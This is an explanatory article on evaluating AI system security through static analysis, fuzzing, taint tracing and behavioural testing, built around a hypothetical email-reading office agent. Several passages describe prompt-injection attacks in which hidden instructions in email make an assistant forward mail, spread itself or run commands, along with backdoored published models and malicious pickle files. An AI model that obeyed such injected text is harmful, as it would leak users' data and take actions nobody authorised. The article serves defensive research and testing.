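# Security evaluation of AI systems: examining the code and the model's behaviour together

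## What has to be examined when an AI system's security is evaluated?

A security evaluation is an organised attempt to find out whether an attacker could steal from a system, mislead it or break it. With most software, evaluators read the code, run it, and occasionally prove that it has certain properties. An AI system also contains a trained model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or an email, into an output. No programmer wrote the model's behaviour line by line, so evaluators can't trace a fault in that behaviour to a particular line of code. The model does nothing on its own. Ordinary code loads it, gives it text and acts on its output, and that code has the same sorts of bugs as any other. Evaluators therefore have to examine the model, the code around it, and the points where data passes between them.

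A hypothetical mid-sized company uses an AI office assistant. Its developers downloaded a publicly available language model (a model that produces text) and wrote software around it. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's document store, sends messages, and runs scripts that produce reports such as monthly sales figures. Software that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output is called an agent. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and developers, describes a similar assistant that reads an email, summarises it and composes a reply with a suggested meeting time.

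### The parts, and what an attacker could gain from each

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts the aims of people who attack generative AI into four categories. An attacker may want to stop the system working for others (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), get at private information (privacy), or get round the owner's limits on its use (misuse). Which of these an attacker can achieve depends on which part of the system they can access.

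A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they largely determine how the model responds. If a company keeps its model private, a thief who copies the weights gets an expensive product for free. If the model is free to download, there is little to steal, and the concern is instead that an attacker will substitute a compromised model. Anyone can publish a model, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a published model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Some backdoors survive further training by the company that downloaded the model. An attacker can also download the same weights and practise attacks on a private copy for weeks before sending the company any email.

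Model-loading code reads the weights from disk and rebuilds the model in memory. Serving code passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Developers rarely write all of this code themselves and take most of it from libraries such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. A flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Google gives the example of a bug in a library's image-reading code that lets an attacker run any program on the server. Some model files also contain instructions as well as weights, including operations that read files or send data over a network. An attacker could combine these operations to steal passwords from a training system without the model ever producing suspicious output.

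A prompt is the text that the model receives. Part of it is the system prompt, in which the developers describe the assistant's job, such as whom it works for and what it should refuse. An attacker who extracts the system prompt learns the company's rules and any secrets left in it, and one who overrides it makes the assistant follow different rules. Overriding is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so the developers' rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all arrive as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to this flaw.

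This makes the mailbox and the document store attractive routes for an attack, since text from either ends up in the prompt and outsiders write much of the mail. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's, and it requires no break-in. Two of the cases in the NIST catalogue fit the office assistant almost exactly. In one, an injected instruction makes a mail program's model forward certain emails to the attacker. In the other, a malicious email makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, as a computer worm would. Retrieved documents also raise the older problem of access rights. If a search returns the salary file to a junior employee's session, the system has already failed under OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit body for software security, even if the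 model then declines to quote the file.

Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. Here, they search, send messages and run a report script. Without tools, a successful prompt injection would only produce a misleading summary, but these tools also let it send a message or run a script that uses the company's database password. Tools can also have their own bugs. If a report script builds its database query by pasting in a customer name that the model supplied, an attacker may be able to include database commands with the name.

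The permission check is ordinary code outside the model that decides whether the software carries out the model's requests. The office assistant's check might allow messages to colleagues but require the user to click to approve anything that leaves the company. An attacker who finds a gap in the check, such as an address format that the code fails to recognise as external, can get the assistant to carry out every action the check was meant to stop. Developers sometimes put such a rule in the system prompt instead, as a sentence telling the model never to write to outsiders. OWASP warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt is not enforced against injection. It advises testers to send forged tool requests straight to the check, bypassing the model.

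The last item to examine is the training data, from which the model acquired its weights. Someone who can plant text in this data may influence how the model later behaves, and someone with only ordinary access to the finished model can sometimes extract passages it memorised, including personal details. The company with the office assistant has probably never seen this data.

### Security and safety

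The discussion so far has assumed a deliberate attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient notice accidental damage. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so to guard against tampering the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

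It is a safety failure if the office assistant misreads a name and sends a contract to the wrong client, and a security failure if a hidden instruction in an email makes it send the same contract to a competitor, though the two may look identical in the log. The distinction affects how an evaluator should interpret an error rate. An error that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary emails may be tolerable if it only happens by accident, but an attacker who discovers which email causes it will send that email every time.

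The terms "safety" and "security" are not used consistently. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The two kinds of failure also overlap in practice. A hijacked car can crash, and an injection attack exploits a model's tendency to trust whatever it reads, which no attacker had to create.

### Four ways of examining a system

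Static analysis means examining code or files for weaknesses without running them. A person can do it, but usually a program does, by searching for known dangerous patterns or tracing where data can travel. In the office assistant, it might show that text from an email can reach the command line of a report script without being checked. Its great advantage over testing is that it can cover code that hardly ever runs. It reveals much less about the model's weights. A scanner may find executable instructions hidden in a model file, but it cannot determine how the model will answer a given email.

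Dynamic analysis means running code under observation to see whether it misbehaves. The evaluator records which files the program opens, which addresses it contacts and whether it crashes. For example, an evaluator could usefully load a downloaded model on an isolated machine and look for network connections that have no reason to exist. Dynamic analysis also includes fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs in search of failures. The findings are less open to dispute because the behaviour was observed, but code that did not run during the observation remains unexamined.

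Formal verification is proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property for all permitted inputs, including those nobody thought of. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so it holds for the real system only as far as the description fits. A permission check is a reasonable candidate because it is small and its rule can be stated exactly. Formal verification takes a lot of work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, even fields with a long history of such proofs, like avionics and cryptography, use them mainly where regulation demands it, and extending them to today's large models needs more research.

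Behavioural testing means giving a model or complete AI system inputs, including hostile ones, and judging what it does. For example, a tester might send an assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions and count how many times a confidential document leaves the company. The share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal is the attack success rate. OWASP asks testers to report such rates instead of a single pass or fail, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Behavioural testing overlaps with dynamic analysis, since both involve running something. In dynamic analysis, the evaluator watches the running code and its memory, files and connections, while behavioural testing judges the content of an answer or the action the model requested. A single run of the whole assistant can serve both purposes.

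The table sets the methods against the parts of the office assistant.

| Part | Static analysis | Dynamic analysis | Formal verification | Behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | File format and embedded code only | Effects of loading the file | Narrow properties, mostly of small models | Responses to the inputs tried |
| Loading and serving code | Yes | Yes | Selected pieces, at high cost | Only through visible faults |
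| Prompts | How the code assembles them | The text as assembled | No | Whether the model keeps to them |
| Mail and retrieved documents | Their path to the model | Which documents a search returns | Access rules | Effect of hostile text |
| Tools | Yes | Yes | Selected pieces | Which tools the model calls, and how |
| Permission checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule is exact | Whether the tested attacks get through |
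| Training data | If available: suspicious entries | No | No | Only through the model's responses |

### How an evaluator decides that something is wrong

All of these methods require some idea of what the system should do. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "The assistant sends no document outside the company unless the user has approved that message" is close to one, and a programmer could turn it into code. "The assistant ignores instructions in emails" is much worse, though it sounds just as firm, because a colleague's "please send me the March figures" is also an instruction in an email, and the user may well want the assistant to act on it.

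A test oracle is the rule or mechanism that decides whether a test passed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats it as a function that takes a record of what testers did to a system and what they observed, and returns true or false. The oracle may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the general rule that a crash is a failure. If nothing better exists, a person has to judge the result, which is slow and expensive. For the office assistant, an oracle can easily check whether a message went to an outside address without approval. But two careful readers could disagree about whether a summary of a supplier's email is fair or was slanted by a line the supplier hid in it.

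Coverage is the share of a system that the tests have exercised, by some stated measure. Conventional code has well-established measures. Testers count the statements that ran, or the branches (the either-or points in a program) that they tried both ways. No comparable count exists for the emails that an AI system might receive. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough, and that practitioners judge each project separately. They also cite evidence from open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, privacy or similar requirements.

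The remaining terms describe a method's mistakes. A false positive is a reported weakness that does not exist, and a false negative is a real weakness that the method missed. Suppose a scanner flags 40 places in the assistant's code, of which 10 are real weaknesses, and misses 5 other real weaknesses. It has produced 30 false positives and 5 false negatives. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 10/40, or 25%, and it has found 10 of the 15 real weaknesses.

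Soundness is the guarantee that whatever a method declares safe really is safe, under its stated assumptions. Barr and colleagues write this for an oracle *D* as *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), where *G* is an imaginary perfect judge: if the oracle accepts behaviour *a*, then *a* really is correct. The converse, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), is completeness, and it means that the oracle never rejects correct behaviour. A sound method has no false negatives and a complete one has no false positives. (Some writers swap the words. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute, whose secure-coding rules many programmers follow, calls a tool sound when it raises no false alarms.)

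Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that rejects every program is sound. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, notes that by Rice's theorem no analyser can be both sound and complete for all programs on any non-trivial question about their behaviour. Meyer in principle prefers false alarms to missed errors, but he adds from experience that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading its reports. If a tool finds nothing in the assistant's code, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the tool is sound, and under what assumptions, before relying on that result.

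### Where AI departs from conventional software

Most of this vocabulary predates language models, and parts of it fit them badly. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, deals with tests of machine-learning components and leaves their integration with the rest of a system aside. Its introduction gives the following reasons why such components need different treatment:

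- **Non-determinism.** A system that goes on learning while in use can give different predictions for the same input at different times, and its security properties can degrade. (A model that has stopped learning can vary as well, if the software picks its words partly at random.)
- **The test oracle problem.** Testers find it harder to assign a verdict, since they do not know all the expected results in advance.
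- **Behaviour formed by data.** Training data shape what a machine-learning system does, so ETSI holds that security testing should extend from the component to the data used for its training or continuous learning.

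## What can static analysis find in an AI system's code?

Static analysis finds ordinary programming faults in the code around a model. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on autonomous vehicles from about 2020, Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial analyser on the source code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in camera images. The analyser reported files that the program opened and never closed, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and places where an attacker might overwrite memory. Many calls released memory without checking that the release was valid. They warn that this could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. Someone who tested only the model's answers might see worse results but have no reason to suspect the memory handling.

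Each of these faults is in one place in the code. The more worrying weaknesses in the office assistant are spread out, because they involve an attacker writing data in one place and that data travelling to another, where it can do damage.

### From source code to a warning

Suppose the assistant contains the following lines, much simplified:

```python
mail = read_inbox()
prompt = RULES + mail
command = call_model(prompt)
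run_script(command)
```

An analyser first parses the code into a tree that records its structure. The tree shows that the second line joins two values, one of which is the mail. The analyser then builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The body of `run_script` may be in another file, where it passes its argument to the operating system's command line, and the call graph connects the two files.

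Next the analyser works out the data flow, meaning where each value comes from and where the program uses it. This is difficult because two names can refer to the same object. If one function puts the mail in a shared list and another takes it out, the analyser must determine that the second function is handling mail. Programmers call this pointer analysis, and the analyser used in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) performs it on the whole program before tracing any untrusted data. GitHub's analyser CodeQL stores its results in a database. Users then search that database with queries written for particular weaknesses (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026).

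Taint analysis traces untrusted data through a program to operations where it could do harm. The technique dates from the 1970s, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Someone first lists the sources, where untrusted data enters; the sinks, where it could do harm; and the sanitisers, which make it harmless. The analyser marks whatever comes from a source as tainted, passes the mark along through assignments and function calls, and removes it at a sanitiser. If a marked value reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path. In the assistant, `read_inbox` is a source and `run_script` is a sink, with the model call between them.

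The result depends heavily on the list of sanitisers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in programs that offer tools to models, both listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In CVE-2025-68144, a program passed text to the command line without cleaning it. The fix was to call library functions instead and accept only listed values. In CVE-2025-68145, the program processed file paths incompletely, so a request could reach files outside the permitted folder. The repaired version works out the full path, then checks that it lies inside the folder. An analyser that accepted the incomplete processing as a sanitiser would have missed the second flaw.

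Many paths also pass through library functions that the analyser can't examine in a reasonable time. For these it uses a summary, which states which inputs reach which outputs. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* uses a language model to write summaries, for 97 functions in its experiments, and then checks whether each is sound, meaning that it omits no real flow. If a summary omits a real flow, the analyser misses every attack that uses that flow. Developers have to repeat the check whenever the program changes. The assistant's `call_model` also needs a summary, but there is no code from which to derive one.

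### Tracing data through a model call

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, report that CodeQL and another widely used analyser, Semgrep, never mark a model's output as a source. In the office assistant, the taint on the mail therefore disappears at the third line, `run_script` receives a value that appears clean, and the analyser reports nothing. The paper illustrates the consequence with CVE-2026-22175, a flaw in a personal assistant called OpenClaw. An attacker's message containing a command becomes part of the prompt. If the model turns the message into a request to run that command, OpenClaw runs it and the attacker can obtain the machine's password file.

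The opposite approach is to mark the output as tainted whenever anything in the prompt was tainted. This never misses a flow through the model, so it would catch the OpenClaw flaw. But the office assistant's prompt nearly always contains some mail or a retrieved document, so the analyser would flag nearly every tool call, including a harmless search of the document store. Developers who get the same warning about every tool will stop reading the warnings, as Meyer found with false alarms in general.

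Some of those warnings would be wrong. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, where a family is a project and its copies. It found that 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, refused the request or lacked the context to use them. The rest affected the output in ways that ranged from a command copied word for word to a choice between yes and no.

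PRISM, the method that Xu, Cheng and colleagues propose, records these differences. It sorts the relation between an input and an output into 25 labels, according to how much of the input survives and what form the output takes. From most to least preserved, the model may copy the input exactly, reword it, summarise it, reduce it to a signal such as a score of 4 for a product review, or keep none of it. The form matters because a command in a tool request can reach the command line, while the same command in an ordinary sentence cannot.

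Language models assign the labels, which the researchers developed on 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs. PRISM reached an F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed flows, of 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method and 47.5% for marking everything as tainted. PRISM also flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one in all six OpenClaw cases tried, though this is a small sample.

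Sightline instead uses the model's internal calculations. Most language models are transformers, which produce each piece of text by giving numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier pieces. Sightline proves that, for a single attention unit, a small change at position *s* can alter the result at position *t* by at most *a* × *c* times the size of the change, where *a* is the attention that *t* gives to *s* and *c* depends on the unit's learned weights and the text. If *a* is zero, nothing passes directly from *s* to *t*. However, a model can give a lot of attention to text it never uses, and text that gets very little attention can still decide the answer.

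Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. It then sets a threshold that keeps the probability of missing a true flow at a randomly chosen call at or below a chosen limit. With the limit set to 1%, it missed about 1% of true flows and removed 43.9–65.6% of the false ones.

Neither method is strictly static analysis, since both need an output that a model has actually produced. The PRISM researchers obtained outputs for their data by having a program invent plausible inputs and then running the prompts. This is a weakness when the concern is an attacker, because a model might ignore the footer of a supplier's emails for months and then obey it on the day it contains an instruction. Sightline's 1% likewise assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to write mail that makes them differ. Sightline's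 one test against attacks was still encouraging. In an agent that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data, it removed about half of the unnecessary taint marks and let no attack through.

An attacker can also influence an action without supplying any of its text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes the movement of content through an agent from influence over which actions it takes. Suppose a hidden line in an email causes the assistant to run the payroll report instead of the sales report. The attacker has determined which report runs, even though the developers wrote both report names and none of the command's text came from the attacker.

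A developer who wants useful warnings today will often do better to list the model's output as an untrusted source, like anything from the internet, than to trace what the model did with the mail. The analyser can then look for paths from that output to a sink that bypass the permission check, and each warning points to something the developer can fix. For `run_script`, a few lines that accept only the names of approved reports would close the path to the command line, although an attacker could still influence which approved report runs.

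### Code execution in language-model frameworks

An early study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), used much the same approach to examine 11 frameworks, which are libraries for building applications, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Many of the frameworks answered questions by having a model write Python code and then running it, so anyone who could influence the model's output might be able to choose what code runs.

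The tool LLMSmith works backwards from functions that execute code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`. It searches for files that mention the function, builds a call graph for only those files, finds the callers, and repeats the process for them until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. It traces calls but not data flow, so the researchers checked by hand whether an attacker could control the data that reached the code-executing function.

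LLMSmith found 51 chains of calls in about 20 seconds, and 44 of them could lead to the execution of arbitrary code. The others failed for reasons the call graph did not show. In Auto-GPT, for example, the code ran inside a container isolated from the rest of the machine. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers. The researchers also attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions and succeeded against 17. These successful attacks are much stronger evidence than a scanner's report, though they concern versions of the frameworks that are now several years old.

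Similar flaws have continued to appear. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in applications built around models and in the software that supports them. It also cites a 2025 flaw in vLLM, a program for serving models. Attackers could run code remotely through the part of vLLM that interprets one model's tool requests.

Developers write most of this software in Python, which makes it harder to analyse. In a language such as C, the programmer declares what type of thing each variable holds. In Python, as Khlaaf and Ryan explain, a name gets its meaning only while the program runs, and the same name can refer to different types of object at different times. Agent software relies heavily on this. A line such as `tool.run(text)` runs whichever tool the software has just selected, perhaps using a name that the model supplied. An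 analyser can connect that line to every function called `run` and include paths that never occur, or it can leave some of those functions out and miss real paths.

Liu and colleagues had difficulty with both the size of the code and the calls that Python makes implicitly. PyCG, an existing tool for building Python call graphs, ran for more than 24 hours on LangChain's roughly 1,600 files without producing a result. Their own tool, LLMSmith, avoided most of that work, but it resolved only six of the eight implicit calls in the 51 call chains, because the function's name doesn't appear where such a call is made. CodeQL and Semgrep both support Python, so Khlaaf and Ryan's statement that static analysis tools for the language were almost non-existent is out of date, but the difficulty they described remains.

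### Surveys of tool servers

The office assistant's developers might use tools that other people wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that provides tools through this protocol. Thousands of these servers are free to download, so researchers can scan them in bulk.

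Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 MCP servers. They discarded those with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a general-purpose static analyser. It flagged 42 (7.2%). The most common problem, a password or access key left in the files, affected 3.6% of servers. They also tried mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP that looks for tool poisoning, in which a tool misleads the model into harmful actions. It worked on 73 servers and flagged potential poisoning in four (5.5%). The researchers chose a sample size with a margin of error of ten percentage points, so the true share could easily be several times higher or close to zero.

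These figures count reports from analysis tools, and the researchers did not confirm that the weaknesses were exploitable. The tools also missed problems that the researchers noticed while installing the servers. One server for reading a user's notes required access to the entire disk, and another approved sensitive operations automatically. According to Hasan and colleagues, mcp-scan missed both because it checks the servers' tool descriptions and not their source code.

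A much larger successor measured how often its own scanner was wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, obtained source code for 14,353 of them, and searched it for patterns belonging to eight types of threat. At first, 11.14% of the scanned servers appeared to have a high-severity weakness. Kraishan then used 414 findings labelled by hand to estimate the scanner's precision for each type, and the figure fell to about 7.6%, so roughly a third of the apparent problem came from false positives. The most common finding, in 9.57% of servers before any correction, was a server that accepts requests over a network without checking who sent them. (The 7.6% is close to SonarQube's 7.2%, but the tools searched for different things and the similarity probably means little.)

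The same survey shows that a scan of a server can quickly go out of date. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% did so silently. Another 4.2% kept their registry name but redirected their network address to a different host, a change the protocol does not notify existing users about.

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examines a further problem that general-purpose analysers have with MCP. To trace untrusted data, an analyser must recognise where it enters, usually from the standard ways in which web frameworks register their functions. MCP servers register tools in many more ways, so an analyser may miss a tool. Standard lists of sources and sinks also fit MCP badly, because data is dangerous in both directions. A model can send a harmful value to a tool, and a tool can fetch a web page containing a prompt injection and return it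 to the model.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) analyses the code twice. The first pass looks for paths from sources to sinks. The second works out which tool a model would have to call to set off each path. The resulting chain guides an attempt to trigger the flaw in the running server.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gathered 53 published vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from GitHub and the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of the flaws collected for *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* were severe, and most involved a failure to check input, which taint analysis is designed to find. Neither collection measures how common such flaws are, because people are more likely to look for and report severe ones.

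### Model files as programs

A static analyser can also examine the file that contains the model. Many PyTorch models are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Most of the instructions recreate numbers, text and lists, but some make Python fetch a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run an operating system command as soon as someone loads the file.

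A file scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them and identifies the functions they would call. It then checks those functions against a list of known dangerous ones or a list of known safe ones. Using a list of dangerous functions produces few false alarms but misses dangerous functions that aren't on it. Using a list of safe functions is stricter, and the scanner will reject some harmless models that use unusual components. Either way, a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights, because the scanner checks only the instructions.

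The safetensors format, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. A file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading code that copies them into memory could still have bugs, and some models come with separate Python files that an evaluator needs to analyse like any other code.

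PyTorch's `weights_only` option is meant to make pickle files safer by restricting them to a short list of approved types and functions. Developers commonly treated it as a safe way to open untrusted files. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even with the option switched on (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. An analyser that counted `weights_only` as a sanitiser would have treated every load that used it as safe, so an evaluator has to check which version of PyTorch is installed as well as the line that loads the model.

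## What does running the code reveal that reading it does not?

Running a program can expose a fault that nobody knew to look for. Before April 2025, an evaluator who knew nothing about the flaw in PyTorch's `weights_only` option could have loaded a malicious model file on an isolated machine and seen it start a command despite that option. But the evaluator would have learned only about that run on that machine.

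### Loading a model in isolation

The company with the office assistant could test a downloaded model this way before using it. Its evaluator would load the model on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds no passwords or company files, and monitor the loading program. Loading a model should involve little more than reading the weights and reserving memory for them, so an attempt to open a password file would stand out.

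Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran attack code in a similar arrangement, using Docker containers (isolated compartments within one operating system) with no network access, 256 MB of memory and a time limit. A large model needs far more memory, but the other restrictions would suit it.

Isolation can also hide the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Malicious code that downloads its main part from the internet will fail without a connection, and code that first checks the date or the name of the company's network may do nothing. Evaluators can imitate some of these conditions, but they can't know which ones an attacker chose.

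Even a file without instructions can cause trouble if the loading code has a bug. Suppose the header of a safetensors file describes a block of 4,000 bytes when only 400 remain. A carelessly written parser (the code that interprets a file) might copy all 4,000 anyway, including 3,600 bytes that belong to something else. There are too many possible malformed headers to write by hand, so evaluators generate them by fuzzing.

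### The fuzzing loop

The most common kind is coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeats four steps:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from a queue, which at the start might hold a few valid model files.
2. It makes altered copies of that input by changing, adding or removing bytes.
3. It runs the program on each copy, while extra instructions inserted by the compiler record which branches of the code run.
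4. If a copy reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds that copy to the queue.

A parser would reject almost any random string of bytes at its first check. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that get further, so it can pass one check after another and reach code that handles, say, an unusual number type.

The simplest test oracle for fuzzing is a crash, but a program that copies too many bytes often doesn't crash. Developers therefore compile the program with sanitisers, which add checks that run with it. (These are unrelated to the sanitisers of taint analysis, which make data harmless.) AddressSanitizer stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it reserved, or uses memory it has already released. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations for which C and C++ define no result, such as adding 1 to the largest integer that a variable can hold. The checks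 slow the program down, so developers mostly use them in testing.

### Faults in machine-learning libraries

A fuzzer produces bytes, but a PyTorch function expects a tensor, which is a grid of numbers with a stated type and shape. Someone has to write a harness, a short program that turns the bytes into valid arguments, calls the function and checks the outcome. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, had a language model write the harnesses from each function's documentation. In the harness for `fmod`, which computes remainders, the first byte sets the type, the second sets the number of dimensions, the next bytes set the size of each dimension, and the rest supply the numbers. `fmod` crashed when the fuzzer's input included a large negative number.

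The tool FlashFuzz spent eight hours on each of 1,151 functions in PyTorch and 662 in TensorFlow, or about 14,500 hours in all. The researchers reported 47 bugs, of which developers confirmed 41 and had fixed 8 by the time of the paper. Developers rejected four others, one was a duplicate and one was still undecided.

These results depended heavily on the harnesses. In a shorter test on 100 functions from each library, FlashFuzz found 11 crashes, but it found none when the language model wasn't given ready-made code for building tensors. A fuzzer may find no crashes simply because its harness can't produce the right inputs.

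Some of the bugs would help an attacker only in particular applications. The PyTorch function `combinations` lists the ways to choose items from a set. If it is asked for every selection of 10 from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed, it should return 184,756 selections. However, it starts by building all 11¹⁰ ordered arrangements, about 26 billion, before discarding the surplus, so it uses up memory and hangs. A single request could stall a service that let strangers choose those arguments, but users of an office assistant would probably never choose them.

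*GPU-Fuzz* (2026) focused on memory errors in individual library operations and found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Most were silent, which is particularly troublesome in a model because the program may continue with wrong numbers and still produce a plausible answer. Developers had acknowledged several of the bugs but not all at the time of the paper, so the count of 13 is less certain than FlashFuzz's count.

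### Comparing two implementations

Testers can't tell from crashes or sanitiser reports that a library multiplied two tensors incorrectly, and they rarely know the right answer in advance. Differential testing gets round this by running the same operation on two implementations and comparing the results. FlashFuzz compared each function's version for ordinary processors (CPUs) with its version for graphics processors (GPUs).

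The results need not match exactly, because computers round decimal numbers and the two versions may add them in a different order. Testers therefore set a tolerance. FlashFuzz used a relative tolerance of 10⁻² and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻³. Under the usual formula for combining them, results *x* and *y* agree if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 10⁻³ + 10⁻² × |*y*|

If *y* is 100, *x* can differ from it by about 1. If *y* is 0.0001, *x* could be −0.0008, which has the opposite sign and is eight times as large in magnitude, and the test would still pass. A tighter tolerance would catch that error but raise more false alarms over harmless rounding.

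FlashFuzz also reported cases in which only one version of an operation failed. TensorFlow's `BiasAdd`, which adds a list of numbers to a tensor, aborted on a GPU when it received a two-dimensional tensor with a certain layout setting. The CPU version accepted the same input.

Someone still has to decide whether a difference is a bug. PyTorch's developers rejected four of the FlashFuzz reports because the function behaved as documented or they considered the difference between CPU and GPU acceptable. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both versions share.

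### Serving engines under load

To save time, a serving engine processes requests from many users in batches and caches intermediate calculations to reuse when another prompt begins with the same text. If this sharing goes wrong, one user's request can affect another user's answer.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, takes timed sequences of requests from several users and alters them by shifting the timing, inserting cancellations and dropped connections, and joining parts of different sequences. The researchers counted 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Developers confirmed 10, and two received CVE numbers.

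One of these faults corrupted the cache. To measure its effect, the researchers asked a model mathematics questions with known answers, first alone, then alongside a normal request, and then alongside a request that triggered the fault. In the last case the model sometimes gave a wrong answer in fluent, well-organised prose, and the server reported no error. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with unrelated text, the corrupted answer stayed exactly the same, so the cause was not prompt injection. A tester who sent the questions one at a time would not have seen the fault.

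Numerical results vary slightly between runs and can change which word a model chooses, so GRIEF can't treat every changed answer as a bug. It replays the requests and finds the first token (a word or part of a word) that differs from the original run. It then compares the probabilities that the model gave the two tokens in the replay. If the replay chose "12" with probability 0.41 and gave the original "15" a probability of 0.40, GRIEF dismisses the difference. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.0001, it reports a fault.

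Another fault let one user disrupt service for everyone else. With eight ordinary users, the server began half of its replies within 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth user then repeatedly sent one permitted type of request for 47 minutes, one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other users' requests received even a first token, half of them after more than 18 seconds. The server did not crash, and service recovered when the ninth user's requests stopped.

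GRIEF also crashed SGLang after about two minutes of fuzzing, with a sequence of 53 events. SGLang accepted each type of request in the sequence on its own and failed only when they overlapped.

### Finding the prompt that reaches a dangerous function

Static analysis may find a path from the office assistant's mailbox to `run_script`, but it doesn't supply an email that would make the model take that path. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, a tool that generates prompts intended to make a model take such paths.

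AgentFuzz begins with static analysis, using CodeQL to find calls to dangerous functions, such as those that run code or query a database, and then tracing the callers backwards. The names of functions and classes along the path usually indicate what a tool does. A language model uses these names to write a request that should make the agent use the tool. In one agent, the path ran through a class called `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck`, so a suitable request would ask for a document search with a permission check.

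AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent, records which functions run, and gives the request a score:

score = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × 1/*x* − *P*

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the path to the dangerous function. *x* is the shortest distance in the code from any of those functions to the dangerous call. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or path, so that it tries others too.

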